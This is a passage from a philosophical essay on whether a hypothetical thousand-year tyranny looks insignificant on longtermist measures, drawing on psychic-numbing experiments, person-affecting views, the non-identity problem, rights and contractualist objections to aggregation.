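A longtermist can use this distinction to say that the tyranny remains just as bad, but becomes less significant as we consider more of human history. According to Kahane, individuals become less significant because many others matter too, not because the universe is large, since nearly all of it contains nothing to care about. By this reasoning, a million empty years after the regime fell would not make its victims less significant, but a million years full of people would.

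This plausibly explains why the tyranny seems to shrink, but it doesn't show that anyone should care about it less. Kahane gives two reasons why numbers dilute significance. The first is that human attention is limited, so nobody can care about every pain in the world. That limit is a fact about us, and it gives a funder good reason to choose carefully. The second is that even someone with unlimited concern would give each thing a smaller share of the total as the number of things increased. But a smaller share of a larger total can be just as much concern. An observer who could respond fully to everything would be just as appalled by the tyranny if 10¹⁸ happy people came after it as if nobody did.

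The stain is also a misleading comparison. It was already trivial, and the tragedy only reminds its owner of that. This does not show that something horrific stops meriting attention when there is enough good elsewhere. Kahane himself says that an observer who surveyed the whole universe would still know about the agony of beings on Earth, and that its value "should still be registered".

### Whether the word "insignificant" can wrong the victims

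Kahane does not discuss whether calling a harm insignificant could itself wrong somebody, but his definition suggests how it might. He writes that something insignificant is "not important enough to care about". Anyone who says this about a tyranny is telling other people not to care about it, which is more than reporting a ratio. If the victims deserve concern, the speaker has encouraged others to withhold it.

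Eight billion people are still alive when the thousand-year regime falls. Suppose one woman among them asks the new government for a public inquiry, and an official replies that the regime took up only eight-millionths of the human future. The figure may be right, but the reply is contemptuous because it treats what happened to her as unworthy of the official's time, much as her former rulers did. It is also irrelevant, because the inquiry does not take money or staff away from the next billion years.

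People often have to rank one person's suffering below another's, and they can do so without insulting anyone. A doctor who treats a heart attack before a broken leg has not wronged the patient with the broken leg, though that patient would have a complaint if the doctor said the leg didn't matter. A foundation that spends its money on preventing extinction and leaves temporary tyrannies to others is in a similar position, provided its reasons are good.

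The difference seems to depend on whether the comparison bears on a choice someone has to make, and whether the person making it acknowledges the harm. By this test, Bostrom's description of disasters as ripples is more defensible than its reputation suggests. He was explaining why people neglect a certain kind of risk, and he called the disasters tragic in the same sentence. His line about the massacre and the misstep is harder to defend, because he needed the distinction between the two kinds of disaster for his argument, but not the joke. Recording a share in a spreadsheet wrongs nobody, at least until someone reads it to a survivor as a verdict on her life.

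### Whether the measure dulls concern

Someone who never says anything callous might still come to care less after years of working with such spreadsheets. Belfield offers some testimony against this, saying that most longtermists started out committed to ending extreme poverty or factory farming and feel very conflicted about choosing between causes. He knows many of them, so he is well informed but may judge them generously. Psychology experiments provide less partial evidence, but it is only indirect.

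The most relevant experiments concern rescue. Fetherstonhaugh, Slovic and colleagues (1997), in *Insensitivity to the Value of Human Life*, asked 162 students at the University of Oregon whether a small country should send a water-purification plane to Rwandan refugees. The plane would keep about 1,500 people alive each day, whether the camp held 11,000 refugees or 250,000. The students chose to send the plane to the small camps 93% of the time and to the large ones only 59%. They rated the benefit at 6.46 for the small camps and 4.54 for the large ones, on a scale from 0 to 8. These figures exclude the 17% of students who wrongly believed that the plane would save more lives in a small camp.

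In an earlier study of 54 students, the researchers asked whether it was better to save 4,500 people in a camp of 11,000 or 4,500 in a camp of 250,000. About 44% preferred the smaller camp, 42% had no preference and 14% preferred the larger one. Few students mentioned sensible reasons for favouring a small camp, such as the possibility that scarce water might start a riot in a large one or that disease might spread back more easily there. In the study with the plane, participants also did not mark down the large camps any further when water was scarcest, although fear of riots or reinfection should have led them to do so.

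A third study asked 165 students to imagine running a medical charity and to say how many lives a treatment would have to save in a year to deserve $10 million. Most (65%) set a higher number for deadlier diseases. Their median answer was 9,000 lives for a disease that killed 15,000 people a year and 100,000 lives for one that killed 290,000. Another 28% gave the same number for every disease, and their median was only 100. When the researchers then told everyone how many lives each treatment would save and presented the treatments side by side, about 60% ranked them by the number of lives saved and only about 16% by the proportion of victims saved.

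If these results carry over to tyranny, a grant-maker who sees a tyranny only as a share of the future will value preventing it less than one who sees how many people it would rule. Putting both figures in the same table should remove much of the difference. But the results may not carry over. Everyone in the large camp was a refugee, and the plane would have left most of the disaster in place, so the students may have been reacting to how futile a small rescue can feel in a huge disaster. Preventing the thousand-year tyranny would save all of its victims, and most of the people who make its share so small would not need rescue.

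In *Proportion Dominance*, Bartels (2006) asked participants to choose between saving 225 people out of 300 and saving 230 out of 920. In one version, which Bartels and Burnett (2011) describe, the people at risk live in two cities where someone has released anthrax. Nearly half of the participants chose to save the 225, although this saved five fewer people. When Bartels had participants reflect on the argument that a life is worth the same whatever the size of the group it belongs to, most agreed with it. People who scored as more analytical thinkers were less likely to favour the larger proportion.

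Mata reached a similar conclusion ten years later in *Proportion dominance in valuing lives* (2016). People who preferred saving 10 out of 10 lives to saving 11 out of 100 tended to deliberate less and do worse on tests of numerical reasoning. The link appeared only when the preference meant saving fewer lives, which suggests that careful thinkers accept considering proportions as long as it doesn't mean more deaths.

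These psychologists judge their participants by a standard that longtermists share. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues write that, in most circumstances, "a life is a life", and that the value of saving some people should not depend on how many others remain unsaved. Longtermists count future people for much the same reason. A longtermist who cared less about the tyranny's victims because the future was long would be failing by longtermist standards too.

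Switching to absolute numbers would not solve the problem, because large totals also numb people. Fetherstonhaugh and colleagues describe an experiment by Summers, Slovic, Hine and Zuliani in which people judged the size of wars from their death tolls. The judgments roughly followed a power law:

perceived size = k × (number of deaths)^0.32,

where k is a constant. On this formula, a war with a thousand times as many deaths seems only about nine times as large. When the researchers expressed the same tolls as deaths per day, the exponent rose to 0.99, and people's judgments kept almost exactly in step with the numbers. So "108 billion people" may convey less about the thousand-year case than the fact that about 274,000 people are born under the regime every day.

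Sympathy can fail to keep up with the number of victims even when only one is added. Slovic (2006) observes in *Psychic Numbing and Genocide* that people who would go to great lengths to rescue one person often become indifferent when that person is "one of many". In *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation*, Markowitz, Slovic and colleagues (2013) cite earlier findings that compassion sometimes declines, rather than just levelling off, as the number of victims grows.

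None of these experiments involved the long-term future, but Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) asked about it in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, using an adapted version of Parfit's comparison. Participants ranked three outcomes from best to worst: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people and a catastrophe that kills everyone. Most ranked them in that order, and these participants then said whether the first or the second difference was greater. Schubert and colleagues counted those who chose the second difference as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

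The researchers ran the study on 1,251 people in Britain and repeated it with 855 Americans and 196 Oxford students. Each participant saw one version of the question. The table gives the percentage who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who ranked the outcomes as expected.

| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic version | 23% | 19% | 37% |
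| The catastrophe kills zebras instead of people | 44% | 35% | not asked |
| The catastrophe sterilizes people instead of killing them | 47% | 29% | not asked |
| A reminder to consider the long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | not asked |
| Survivors go on to a very long and very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% |

All the differences from the basic version were statistically significant except the one for sterilization in the American sample. Schubert and colleagues conclude that, without prompting, people focus on the immediate victims but think more about the lost future when the victims are zebras or nobody dies.

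The short reminder about the distant future roughly doubled the proportion who found extinction uniquely bad. That gives some support to Singer's remark about the lens, since so little text changed how people compared two disasters. But the participants said only which difference was greater, not how bad they thought the deaths were. Someone could change their answer because the lost future now seemed larger, while feeling just as much for the dead.

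Schubert and colleagues also asked the same question of people devoted to reducing existential risk, who consistently found extinction uniquely bad. This can't show that the work changed their views, since they may have chosen the work because of those views.

None of these experiments tested judgments about tyranny. Their victims had cholera, faced anthrax, or died in an unnamed catastrophe. A direct test would describe the thousand-year regime to everyone, then give one group the number of people it ruled, another its share of the future, and a third both figures. Each group would say how bad the regime was and how much a government should spend to prevent it. If the group given only the share gave lower answers to both questions than the group given only the number, that would directly support Singer's worry. If the group given both figures did not give lower answers, adding a column to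 the table for the number of people ruled would fix the problem. Testing the effect of years of exposure would require asking new grant-makers the same questions, then asking them again several years later.

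## Person-affecting objections and victims who would not otherwise exist

On the share measure, extinction is far worse than the thousand-year tyranny because lives that never begin count as losses. On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse, or bad, for someone who exists in it or will exist anyway. If humanity died out tomorrow, the happy people who might have lived in the year 3000 would not be worse off, because they would never exist. This view therefore doesn't count their missing lives as losses, which removes the huge total that made the tyranny look tiny.

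*The Asymmetry, Uncertainty, and the Long Term* (Thomas, 2019) illustrates how much depends on those missing lives by comparing a future of 10²⁰ flourishing lives with one in which nobody else is ever born. For someone who maximizes expected total welfare, a one-in-a-billion chance of the first future instead of the second would justify destroying all the well-being of the 8 billion people now alive, ten times over.

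If we leave out the lives that extinction would prevent, it harms only people who are already alive. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, put their loss at about 40 years each for the 6 billion people then alive, a disaster "in the same big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. For 8 billion people, the loss would be 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years, and people would live 25 times as many under the tyranny. The tyranny's victims therefore account for most of the life-years in the comparison if all of them count, but on some person-affecting views most of them do not.

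### Narrow views, wide views and the asymmetry

Person-affecting views differ over people whose existence depends on a choice. In a talk about his paper, Thomas imagines a present generation deciding whether to make a small sacrifice. If it doesn't, three people will later have slightly good lives. If it does, three different people will exist instead and have better lives.

On a narrow view, the present generation should not make the sacrifice. Doing so would make that generation worse off, and the three people with slightly good lives could not have had better ones, because they would otherwise not have existed. On a wide view, the better lives count in favour of the sacrifice even though they belong to different people.

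Either view can include the asymmetry, the claim that we ought not to create people with bad lives but need not create people with good ones. A bad life is one that is worse than nothing for the person living it. Thomas explains the asymmetry's appeal in terms of victims. Someone created with a bad life has a complaint, whereas nobody exists to complain of not having been created.

If the tyranny makes life not worth living, everyone born into it has a complaint even on a narrow person-affecting view. The difficulty arises when the regime's subjects suffer badly but still have lives worth living.

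### The non-identity problem under the regime

Parfit set out the non-identity problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). It concerns people whose lives are worth having but contain a flaw without which those people could not have existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* calls such lives "unavoidably flawed".

Take Ines, born in the regime's 400th year. The police watch her, she cannot choose her work, and she spends three years in prison for a joke. She also has friends and children, and on balance she is glad to be alive. The argument that the takeover did not harm her goes like this:

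1. Ines grew from a particular egg and a particular sperm. If her parents had conceived a child a few months earlier or later, it would have been a different child.
2. A world takeover changes where people work, when they meet and whom they marry. Within months, it changes almost every conception on Earth. By the time of Ines's birth, those changes have run through about sixteen generations.
3. If the takeover had failed, Ines would therefore never have existed. Other people would have lived in her century, and lived in freedom.
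4. Her life is worth living, so it is not worse for her than never existing.
5. An act harms someone only if it makes them worse off than they would otherwise have been.

It follows that the takeover did not harm Ines. The same argument applies to nearly all of the 100 billion people born after the takeover, who make up 93% of those who live under the regime. The exceptions are the roughly 75 million babies who were already in the womb on the first day. Bostrom makes the same exception for fetuses and fertilized eggs.

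That leaves the 8 billion people alive at the takeover. They live under the regime for an average of only 40 years, so they account for 4% of its life-years. If we count only them, the tyranny covers 3.2 × 10¹¹ life-years, the same number that extinction would take from them.

Thomas's formulas for narrow and wide views show how the loss depends on the quality of life under the regime. As before, a good year is worth 1 and a year under the regime is worth w. Assume that everyone born under the regime has the same quality of life, and that the free history would have had the same population. Measured in good life-years, the loss from the takeover is then roughly:

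narrow loss = (1 − w) × 3.2 × 10¹¹, plus (−w) × 7.7 × 10¹² if w is below zero

wide loss = (1 − w) × 8 × 10¹²

| Value of a year under the regime (w) | Loss on a narrow view | Loss on a wide view |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.9 × 10¹¹ | 4.8 × 10¹² |
| 0 | 3.2 × 10¹¹ | 8 × 10¹² |
| −1 | 8.3 × 10¹² | 1.6 × 10¹³ |

On the narrow view, people born after the takeover add to the loss only if their welfare falls below zero, and then only by the amount below zero. A ruler who kept them just above zero would have done them no harm by taking power.

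Few people would accept this as a defence. Gregory Kavka's *The Paradox of Future Individuals* (1982) describes a similar case, in which a couple agree to conceive a child in order to sell it into slavery. The child's life is worth living, and the child would not have existed without the contract. Nearly everyone thinks the couple have done something terrible to the child, which suggests that one of the premises is false. The one most often doubted is the fifth, that harming someone requires making them worse off.

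### One takeover or a thousand years of decisions

Even if we keep that premise, the argument applies only to the takeover, not to what happens to Ines after her conception. When the police arrest her for the joke, she already exists, and she would be better off if they had left her alone, so the arrest harms her even on the narrowest view of harm.

The same is true of the decision to stay in power. In any year, the rulers could have stepped down, which would have benefited the 8 billion people then alive. Each year they stay deprives those people of 8 × 10⁹ × (1 − w) good life-years, counting only that year. Over a thousand years the total is 8 × 10¹² × (1 − w), which is the full wide loss. So when life under the tyranny is worth living, a narrow view gives two figures for it, and the sum of a thousand yearly decisions is 25 times the figure for the takeover as a single event.

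So the non-identity problem is much more serious for prevention than for blame. A court sitting after the regime's fall could count Ines among the victims of its later rulers without any unusual theory of harm. A funder deciding today whether to help prevent the takeover is choosing between two histories with different people in them. If the funder succeeds, Ines never exists, so she is not spared prison. Existential-risk researchers use the share measure mainly for decisions like the funder's, and in those decisions the narrow view leaves her out.

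AI-backed rule could also make it harder to assign blame. If AI systems preserved the founder's aims, as Finnveden and colleagues describe, and no human decided anything after the first generation, the last human choice might come before any of the later victims were conceived. The arrest would still harm Ines, but the person who arranged it four centuries earlier could point out that she owes her existence to the same plan.

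### Harm as a bad state

One solution is to say that an act can harm someone by putting them in a bad state, whether or not they would otherwise have been better off. Seana Shiffrin defended a view of this kind in *Wrongful Life, Procreative Responsibility, and the Significance of Harm* (1999). In her best-known example, a rich man who cannot land on an island drops gold on its inhabitants from a plane. One piece breaks a man's arm but makes him a millionaire. The injured man may be better off overall, but the rich man harmed him without his consent. For Shiffrin, harm involves imposing conditions on people that conflict with what they would reasonably will for their own lives.

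In *Can We Harm and Benefit in Creating?* (2004), Elizabeth Harman argues that an action harms someone if it causes them pain, early death, bodily damage or deformity, even if they would not have existed without it.

Both accounts count Ines as harmed, though they differ in what they treat as harm. Harman's list includes torture and early death, but a healthy woman who is forbidden to vote, travel or read what she likes may suffer nothing on it. Shiffrin's account easily covers those restrictions if the woman hates them, but it is harder to apply if the regime has raised her to want nothing else.

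An obvious objection to these accounts is that they imply ordinary parents harm their children, since every life includes pain and ends in death. Shiffrin accepts that having children is morally more troubling than people suppose. Harman argues that the benefits of a life cannot justify its harms when the alternative would have provided comparable benefits without comparable harms, even to different people. Her reply suits the tyranny better, because the free history meets that condition.

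Measuring the harm raises a less obvious problem. About 100 billion people would also have been born in the free history, and nearly all of them would have felt pain, so the number of people who end up in some bad state is about the same in both histories. To find out how much harm the takeover did, we have to add up the bad states in one population and subtract the total for a different population. This is already the kind of comparison that wide views make, except that it counts only bad states.

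### Rights violated at no net loss

James Woodward's *The Non-Identity Problem* (1986) argues that an act can violate someone's rights without making them worse off. He gives the example of Viktor Frankl, a psychiatrist who survived Nazi concentration camps. Even if imprisonment gave Frankl a depth of character that made his life better overall, the Nazis still wronged him. Similarly, an airline that refuses to sell a man a ticket because of his race wrongs him, even if the plane crashes and the refusal saves his life.

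This fits tyranny better than many of the non-identity cases philosophers discuss. When a child inherits a painful disease, nobody could have given that child a life without it, so it is unclear what right the parents violated. But anyone in the regime could have respected Ines's right not to go to prison for a joke, on any day of her life. The founders also knew that their plan would create people with such rights and then violate those rights.

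Parfit raised the possibility that someone like Ines would waive her rights because she is glad to exist. But she can be glad to be alive without consenting to prison. Even if she does not regret that the takeover happened, she can object to how its heirs treated her.

A count of rights violations would include all 108 billion people if the regime violated everyone's rights, whether or not their lives were worth living. But it would leave out losses that violate no right. If people under the regime were poorer and sicker than people in the free history would have been, but had no right to anything better, the count would not include that difference.

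If future violations give the funder a reason to prevent the takeover, they also seem to give a reason to prevent any population in which some people will violate others' rights. That includes every free society so far, and extinction would prevent the violations more reliably than democracy would. To avoid this conclusion, the account needs to hold either that the good in people's lives can justify creating them despite some violations, or that the funder has duties that concern tyranny in particular.

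### Comparing populations

Wide views avoid these puzzles by dropping the requirement that the same person be worse off. One version that Thomas discusses pairs people in one history with counterparts in the other. Ines's counterpart is whoever would have filled her place in the free history, and the difference between their lives counts as if it were a loss to one person. Thomas prefers to work with averages rather than any particular pairing. If one history has more people than the other, the extra people count against it if their lives are bad but do not count in its favour if their lives are good.

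In the thousand-year case, both histories have 8 billion people at a time, so everyone has a counterpart and the whole loss counts. Wide views can also account for shortened lives, which a total of life-years misses. If people under the regime die at 60 instead of 80, more people live in total, but the number of life-years stays the same. On Thomas's version, the extra people do not make up for the shortened lives. If w is 0.4, each life under the regime is worth 24 good years instead of 32, while a counterpart's life is worth 80. The loss for those born after the takeover rises from about 4.8 × 10¹² to 5.6 × 10¹² good life-years.

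The drawback is that Ines's own complaint disappears. That someone else would have had a better life in her place is a complaint about the world, and she might reasonably find it an odd or even insulting account of what the regime did to her. Parfit concluded that Theory X, the theory he was looking for, "will not take a person-affecting form". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that at least some impersonal theories lead directly to the repugnant conclusion that a vast population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

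Wide views give no weight to happy lives that extinction prevents, but they do give weight to improving future lives, however distant and whoever lives them. In a future of 10¹⁸ life-years on Earth, a policy that improved each one by 1% would be worth 10¹⁶ good life-years. With w at 0.4, that is about 2,000 times the loss from the tyranny. The same reasoning that gives the later-born victims their full weight therefore makes their loss look small beside a slight improvement to all later lives.

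A view that counts only bad lives, and so doesn't count extinction as a loss, has a version of the same problem. If one in a thousand of those 10¹⁸ life-years were part of a life worse than nothing, there would be 10¹⁵ life-years of misery, 125 times the number lived under the tyranny.

### What very long lives would change

Some longtermists reply that the far future matters even on person-affecting views, because people alive today might live to see it. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of the necessary breakthroughs within our lifetimes below 1%. If those breakthroughs could give living people billions of subjective years, even a 1% chance might be worth an enormous amount to them. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom added that minds running on computers could have unlimited lifespans. He wrote that even on a person-affecting view, we should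 judge a technologically mature civilization by its prospects over the rest of the universe's lifetime.

In *Prudential Longtermism*, Gustafsson and Kosonen calculate that if medicine stopped ageing and people kept the annual death rate of a 30-year-old American, about 0.13%, they would live another 770 years on average. They calculate that if the chance of this is above 8%, most of the years a 30-year-old can expect to live are more than a century away.

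Gustafsson and Kosonen require an expected lifespan of about a million years for the far future to matter overwhelmingly more to a person than the next century. Stopping ageing would be enough only if the annual risk of death also fell to one in a million. So they turn to uploading, which means scanning a brain and running it as a computer simulation. A single long-running copy may not be enough, because it would gradually forget the person it came from. It would have to retain 99.9999% of its psychology each year on the weighting they find compelling. Their case therefore rests mainly on making very many copies and adding up how well they all do.

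That addition is the most doubtful step. Gustafsson and Kosonen defend it by comparing one copy that lives for four years with two that live for three years each. Adding a second copy with one good year does not make the four-year outcome worse for the original person. Taking a year from the first copy to give the second two more years then seems to make the outcome better for that person. So two copies that live for three years each must be better for that person than one that lives for four. Someone who thinks a second copy is a different person will not accept the argument.

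Longer lives would also change who the tyranny's victims are. At the death rate Gustafsson and Kosonen use, people alive at the takeover would live through an average of about 560 of the regime's thousand years. If the population stayed at 8 billion, they would account for 56% of the life-years under the regime instead of 4%, and the non-identity problem would apply to less than half of those life-years. This assumes the rulers would let their subjects have the treatment.

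If a woman lived for a million years, a thousand years of tyranny would take up 0.1% of her life, the same share as in a million-year human future. But she would enjoy the other 999,000 years herself, so she might sensibly regard the tyranny as a bad beginning to a good life. Ines gets no such compensation, because other people enjoy the recovery.

As a guide to policy, the long-life reply leads somewhere that many longtermists would not want to go. Gustafsson and Kosonen acknowledge that it favours taking greater existential risks with AI, since fast progress might deliver life extension in time for people now alive. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, does the arithmetic for existing people. If they have 40 years left without superintelligence and 1,400 with it, launching it immediately raises their life expectancy whenever

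(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

where x is the chance that it kills everyone. That holds for any x below about 97%. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he says that he would not argue that this is the correct moral stance, though it may be one component of a more plausible view. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, reads the paper as mostly favouring a rush towards superintelligence and calls such a position "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

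A standard that covers only existing people is worse for the tyranny's victims than the narrow view above. It excludes everyone born later, including people whose lives are worse than never existing. By that standard, the regime could torture the next thirty generations without adding to the loss.

### The asymmetry and the long term

Thomas offers longtermists a better reply, because it gives those later generations weight. He considers a world that will probably have a great future but has a small chance of extinction and an equal chance of a "drab" future, in which the average life is barely worth living and some lives are bad. People today can do nothing, pay to remove the risk of extinction, or pay the same amount to replace the drab future with a great one.

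Thomas tests four theories that include the asymmetry, two narrow and two wide. All four rule out doing nothing if the bad lives in the drab future outweigh the loss to present people. None requires removing the risk of extinction, though two permit it. So the asymmetry can still require sacrifices for the distant future, chiefly to prevent bad lives, and a long and cruel tyranny is an obvious source of them.

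The asymmetry is harder to apply when a future contains both good and bad lives. Suppose we must choose between painless extinction now and the thousand-year tyranny followed by a long and happy recovery. If only complaints count, and life under the regime is worse than nothing, extinction is better, because the regime's victims would have complaints and the happy people who never exist would not. Thomas resists this conclusion using the philosopher Joshua Gert's distinction between reasons that require an act and reasons that only justify it. The happy lives after the regime cannot make it obligatory to keep humanity going, but they can make it permissible, despite the misery under the regime.

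How far this justification extends makes a large difference to the victims. Suppose the regime tortures a tenth of its subjects, so that each year of their lives is worth −2, while each year of the other subjects' lives is worth 0.4. On a version that Thomas mentions but tentatively rejects, good lives can cancel out bad lives in the same history. Averaged over all subjects, the good lives add 0.36 a year and the tortured lives subtract 0.2, so the torture of everyone born after the takeover does not count in the comparison with freedom. On the version he prefers, good lives under the regime cannot justify the torture, because the free history would have contained even more good life and no torture.

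People who doubt that extinction is very bad need a benchmark other than extinction if they want to call a permanent totalitarian takeover an existential catastrophe. Greaves suggests that the right benchmark probably depends on why they doubt it. Someone with a wide person-affecting view can object that the takeover makes future lives worse than the lives other people would have had without it, while someone who accepts the asymmetry can object if the regime makes lives worse than never existing.

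But someone with a narrow view has little reason to object to a tyranny's permanence if life under the regime stays worth living. Once the last of the original 8 billion has died, nobody is left whom the takeover made worse off. On this view, a tyranny that lasts a century is as bad as one that lasts a thousand years or never ends.

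## Objections from rights, individual complaints and domination

Ines gets nothing from the recovery, and critics of adding up value hold that this matters however long and happy the later centuries are.

### Rights and the separateness of persons

One person can sensibly accept a bad year for the sake of many good ones, because the same person bears the loss and gets the benefit. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that classical utilitarianism extends this reasoning to a whole society, as if its members were one person. He complained that it "does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick similarly argued in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that when some people suffer so that others can benefit, no larger social being suffers now and gains later. Philosophers call this idea the separateness of persons.

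The share measure is open to this objection because it adds up value across human history as if it were a single life. In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) compare humanity to an imprudent teenager whose most important decisions matter mainly for the rest of their life, not for short-term enjoyment. The comparison explains the stakes well, but unlike a teenager who wastes a year, Ines does not live through the years that follow.

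A longtermist can accept that benefits to later people do not compensate a tyranny's victims. Someone who calculates that the tyranny destroyed 0.1% of the future's value has not claimed that the other 99.9% compensated them. The separateness of persons is a reason not to treat the recovery as compensation, but it does not show that the recovery has no value.

Each victim of a tyrannical regime has a claim based on rights, and that claim does not depend on any total. If the secret police torture a man, they violate his right not to be tortured, and nothing that happens to other people in later centuries makes that violation smaller.

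Someone who cares about rights might try to minimize violations of them. Nozick called this a "utilitarianism of rights" and rejected it, because it would allow officials to punish an innocent man if that stopped a mob from violating the rights of many others. He thought of rights as side constraints, limits on what anyone may do to a person, even to prevent more violations elsewhere. He left open whether people may break these constraints to avoid "catastrophic moral horror".

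Counting only rights violations ranks tyrannies in much the same way as measuring the share of humanity's future potential they destroy. If humanity has a million years ahead of it, a permanent tyranny over 8 billion people at a time would have about 100 trillion victims. A thousand-year tyranny of the same size would have 108 billion, about 0.1% as many.

Longtermists can reply that future people have rights too, and that a permanent tyranny violates more rights. Floris (2026), in *Intergenerational moral inequality and the long-term future*, defends the first claim on deontological grounds, which concern what we owe to people rather than the value of outcomes. He argues that distant future people already have a moral status as "expected persons", which gives them at least some rights now. Gardner, in *A Deontological Approach to Future Consequences*, also argues that deontologists can recognise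 reasons against harming future people, despite the non-identity problem.

This is a good reply to someone who wants to minimize violations, but it does not weaken a side constraint. Such a constraint forbids a would-be dictator from setting up either regime, so the dictator cannot defend the shorter one by pointing out that the longer one would have had more victims.

Side constraints give little guidance to people who are not tempted to break them. A foundation that funds asteroid detection instead of work against tyranny does not itself imprison anyone. Side constraints forbid its staff to help a tyrant take power, but they don't settle which disaster the staff should work hardest to prevent. A rights theorist could add a duty to protect people from violations by others, but the foundation would then have to decide whom to protect first, and the number of people at risk would matter again.

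### Comparing complaints one at a time

T. M. Scanlon's contractualism sets priorities without adding up different people's interests. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), Scanlon argues that an act is right if it is permitted by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Curran's *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* explains two restrictions on what counts as a reason to reject a principle. People can object only to how a principle affects them, not to its effect on total welfare. They also have to object individually, so a million people with headaches cannot combine their complaints into one.

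In Scanlon's best-known example, a man called Jones is trapped in a television station's transmitter room, receiving painful electric shocks. To rescue him, the staff would have to interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks they must do so however many people are watching, because no single viewer stands to lose nearly as much as Jones.

Refusing to add complaints together has odd results when the harms are similar in severity. If we can save either one person from death or ten from quadriplegia, it seems reasonable to add the ten complaints together. Frances Kamm and Alex Voorhoeve have developed views that allow this, known as limited aggregation. On these views, comparable claims may be added, but no number of small claims can outweigh one far more serious claim.

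The difficulty is deciding which claims are comparable. Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, draws a test for this from Voorhoeve's work. On this test, a person's complaint counts against someone else's graver one only if that person would be permitted to let the other suffer the graver harm rather than bear the smaller one. Nobody may let a stranger die to avoid a sore throat, so no number of sore throats counts against a death.

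On a wide person-affecting view, a 1% improvement to 10¹⁸ later life-years came to about 2,000 times the loss from the tyranny. Limited aggregation could help the tyranny's victims here, because that total is irrelevant if a 1% loss is too slight to count against a life of terror.

Whether a 1% loss is too slight to count depends on how we describe it. Over an 80-year life, 1% is nearly ten good months, and many people would say that you may refuse to give up ten months of your life to save a stranger. If so, the later claims count and the victims are outweighed again. A loss of 0.01% is only about three days, which is much easier to dismiss. Under limited aggregation, then, tiny losses to later people do not outweigh the victims' claims, but modest ones might.

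### Near-certain terror against a one-in-a-million risk

Most decisions about the far future change people's chances instead of giving them a definite benefit, so contractualists need a way to judge complaints about risk. Judging them *ex ante* means looking at each person's prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Judging them *ex post* means considering the complaints people would have under each possible outcome, such as the complaint of whoever ends up in prison. Because the decision-maker does not yet know the outcome, they have to discount each *ex post* complaint by how unlikely the decision is to affect it.

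Suppose a charity can smuggle 1,000 people out of a dictatorship where they would almost certainly spend their lives in terror. For the same money, it could remove a one-in-a-million risk of an equally terrible life for each of 10 billion people in the far future. On average, the second project spares

10¹⁰ × 10⁻⁶ = 10,000 people,

ten times as many as the first. The numbers are invented, but the reasoning follows a case of Curran's in which a philanthropist chooses between curing ten dying patients and funding AI security research.

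| How the charity judges the case | Claims of the 1,000 subjects | Claims of the 10 billion future people | Which project wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding up expected benefits | 1,000 lives | 10,000 lives | The future project |
| *Ex ante*, one person at a time | Nearly full strength | One-millionth strength | The rescue |
| *Ex post*, if each person's risk is separate | 1,000 at nearly full strength | About 10,000 at nearly full strength | The future project |
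| *Ex post*, if everyone shares one risk | 1,000 at nearly full strength | 10 billion at one-millionth strength | The rescue |

If each future person's risk is independent, almost certainly close to 10,000 people would suffer without the project. The charity can tell the 1,000 subjects that it left them behind to spare a larger group from the same fate. Scanlon allows us to save the greater number when the individual complaints are equally strong.

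But an asteroid either hits the Earth or misses, and a world takeover succeeds or fails, so either all 10 billion people suffer or none do. The charity's money has a 99.9999% chance of making no difference to any of them. The charity therefore can't justify its choice to the 1,000 by pointing to a larger group. Curran concludes that both ways of judging favour the people facing near-certain harm.

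Limited aggregation does not change this result if tiny risks fail Voorhoeve's test. Curran thinks they fail it, and gives the example of Harry, who sees a child choking on the other side of a dangerous road. Harry must cross to help, despite a very small risk of being killed. If he must take that risk for the child's sake, then by Voorhoeve's test complaints about tiny risks do not count against a near-certain death.

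Neither the *ex ante* nor the *ex post* approach suits every tyranny. Heikkinen (2022), in *Strong Longtermism and the Challenge from Anti-Aggregative Moral Views*, defends the *ex ante* approach with an example adapted from the philosopher Johann Frick. A million children will die without a vaccine. One vaccine leaves each child with a 1% chance of death, while another is certain to kill 10,000 children who carry a known gene. About 10,000 children die either way, so the vaccines look the same *ex post*, but most people would choose the first.

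Suppose a regime picks 1% of its 8 billion subjects by lottery and imprisons them for life. Each subject has only a weak *ex ante* complaint, because each faces only a 1% risk before the draw, yet 80 million people will go to prison. The *ex post* approach gives the better answer here because it considers the complaints those prisoners will have.

A more serious problem with using Curran's argument on behalf of the victims is that it supports a strong complaint only when a person's suffering is close to certain. The thousand-year tyranny is only a possibility, and spending money today to make it slightly less likely improves each victim's prospects by a tiny amount. The victims' complaints are therefore as weak as those of people whom an asteroid might kill.

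Curran applies her argument to preventing suffering as well as extinction, and assumes for the sake of argument that the non-identity problem does not weaken future people's complaints. Heikkinen suggests that longtermists might answer critics of aggregation by concentrating on the worst futures, but notes that the same discounting could undermine this reply too. Contractualism therefore gives strong support to people already living under a tyranny but very little to those who might live under one later. A funder who followed it would probably prioritize present illness and poverty over preventing either extinction or the thousand-year case.

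### The cost of refusing to add people up

Curran accepts that her argument may count against contractualism rather than longtermism. In her example, a city of 10 million people lies beneath a volcano that has a 0.05% chance of erupting and killing them all. The government can pay either for engineering work that would protect the city or for treatment that would save one dying man, Donald. The engineering work would save 5,000 lives on average, and most people would expect a government to do it. But each resident can complain only about a small risk, so the contractualist has to save Donald.

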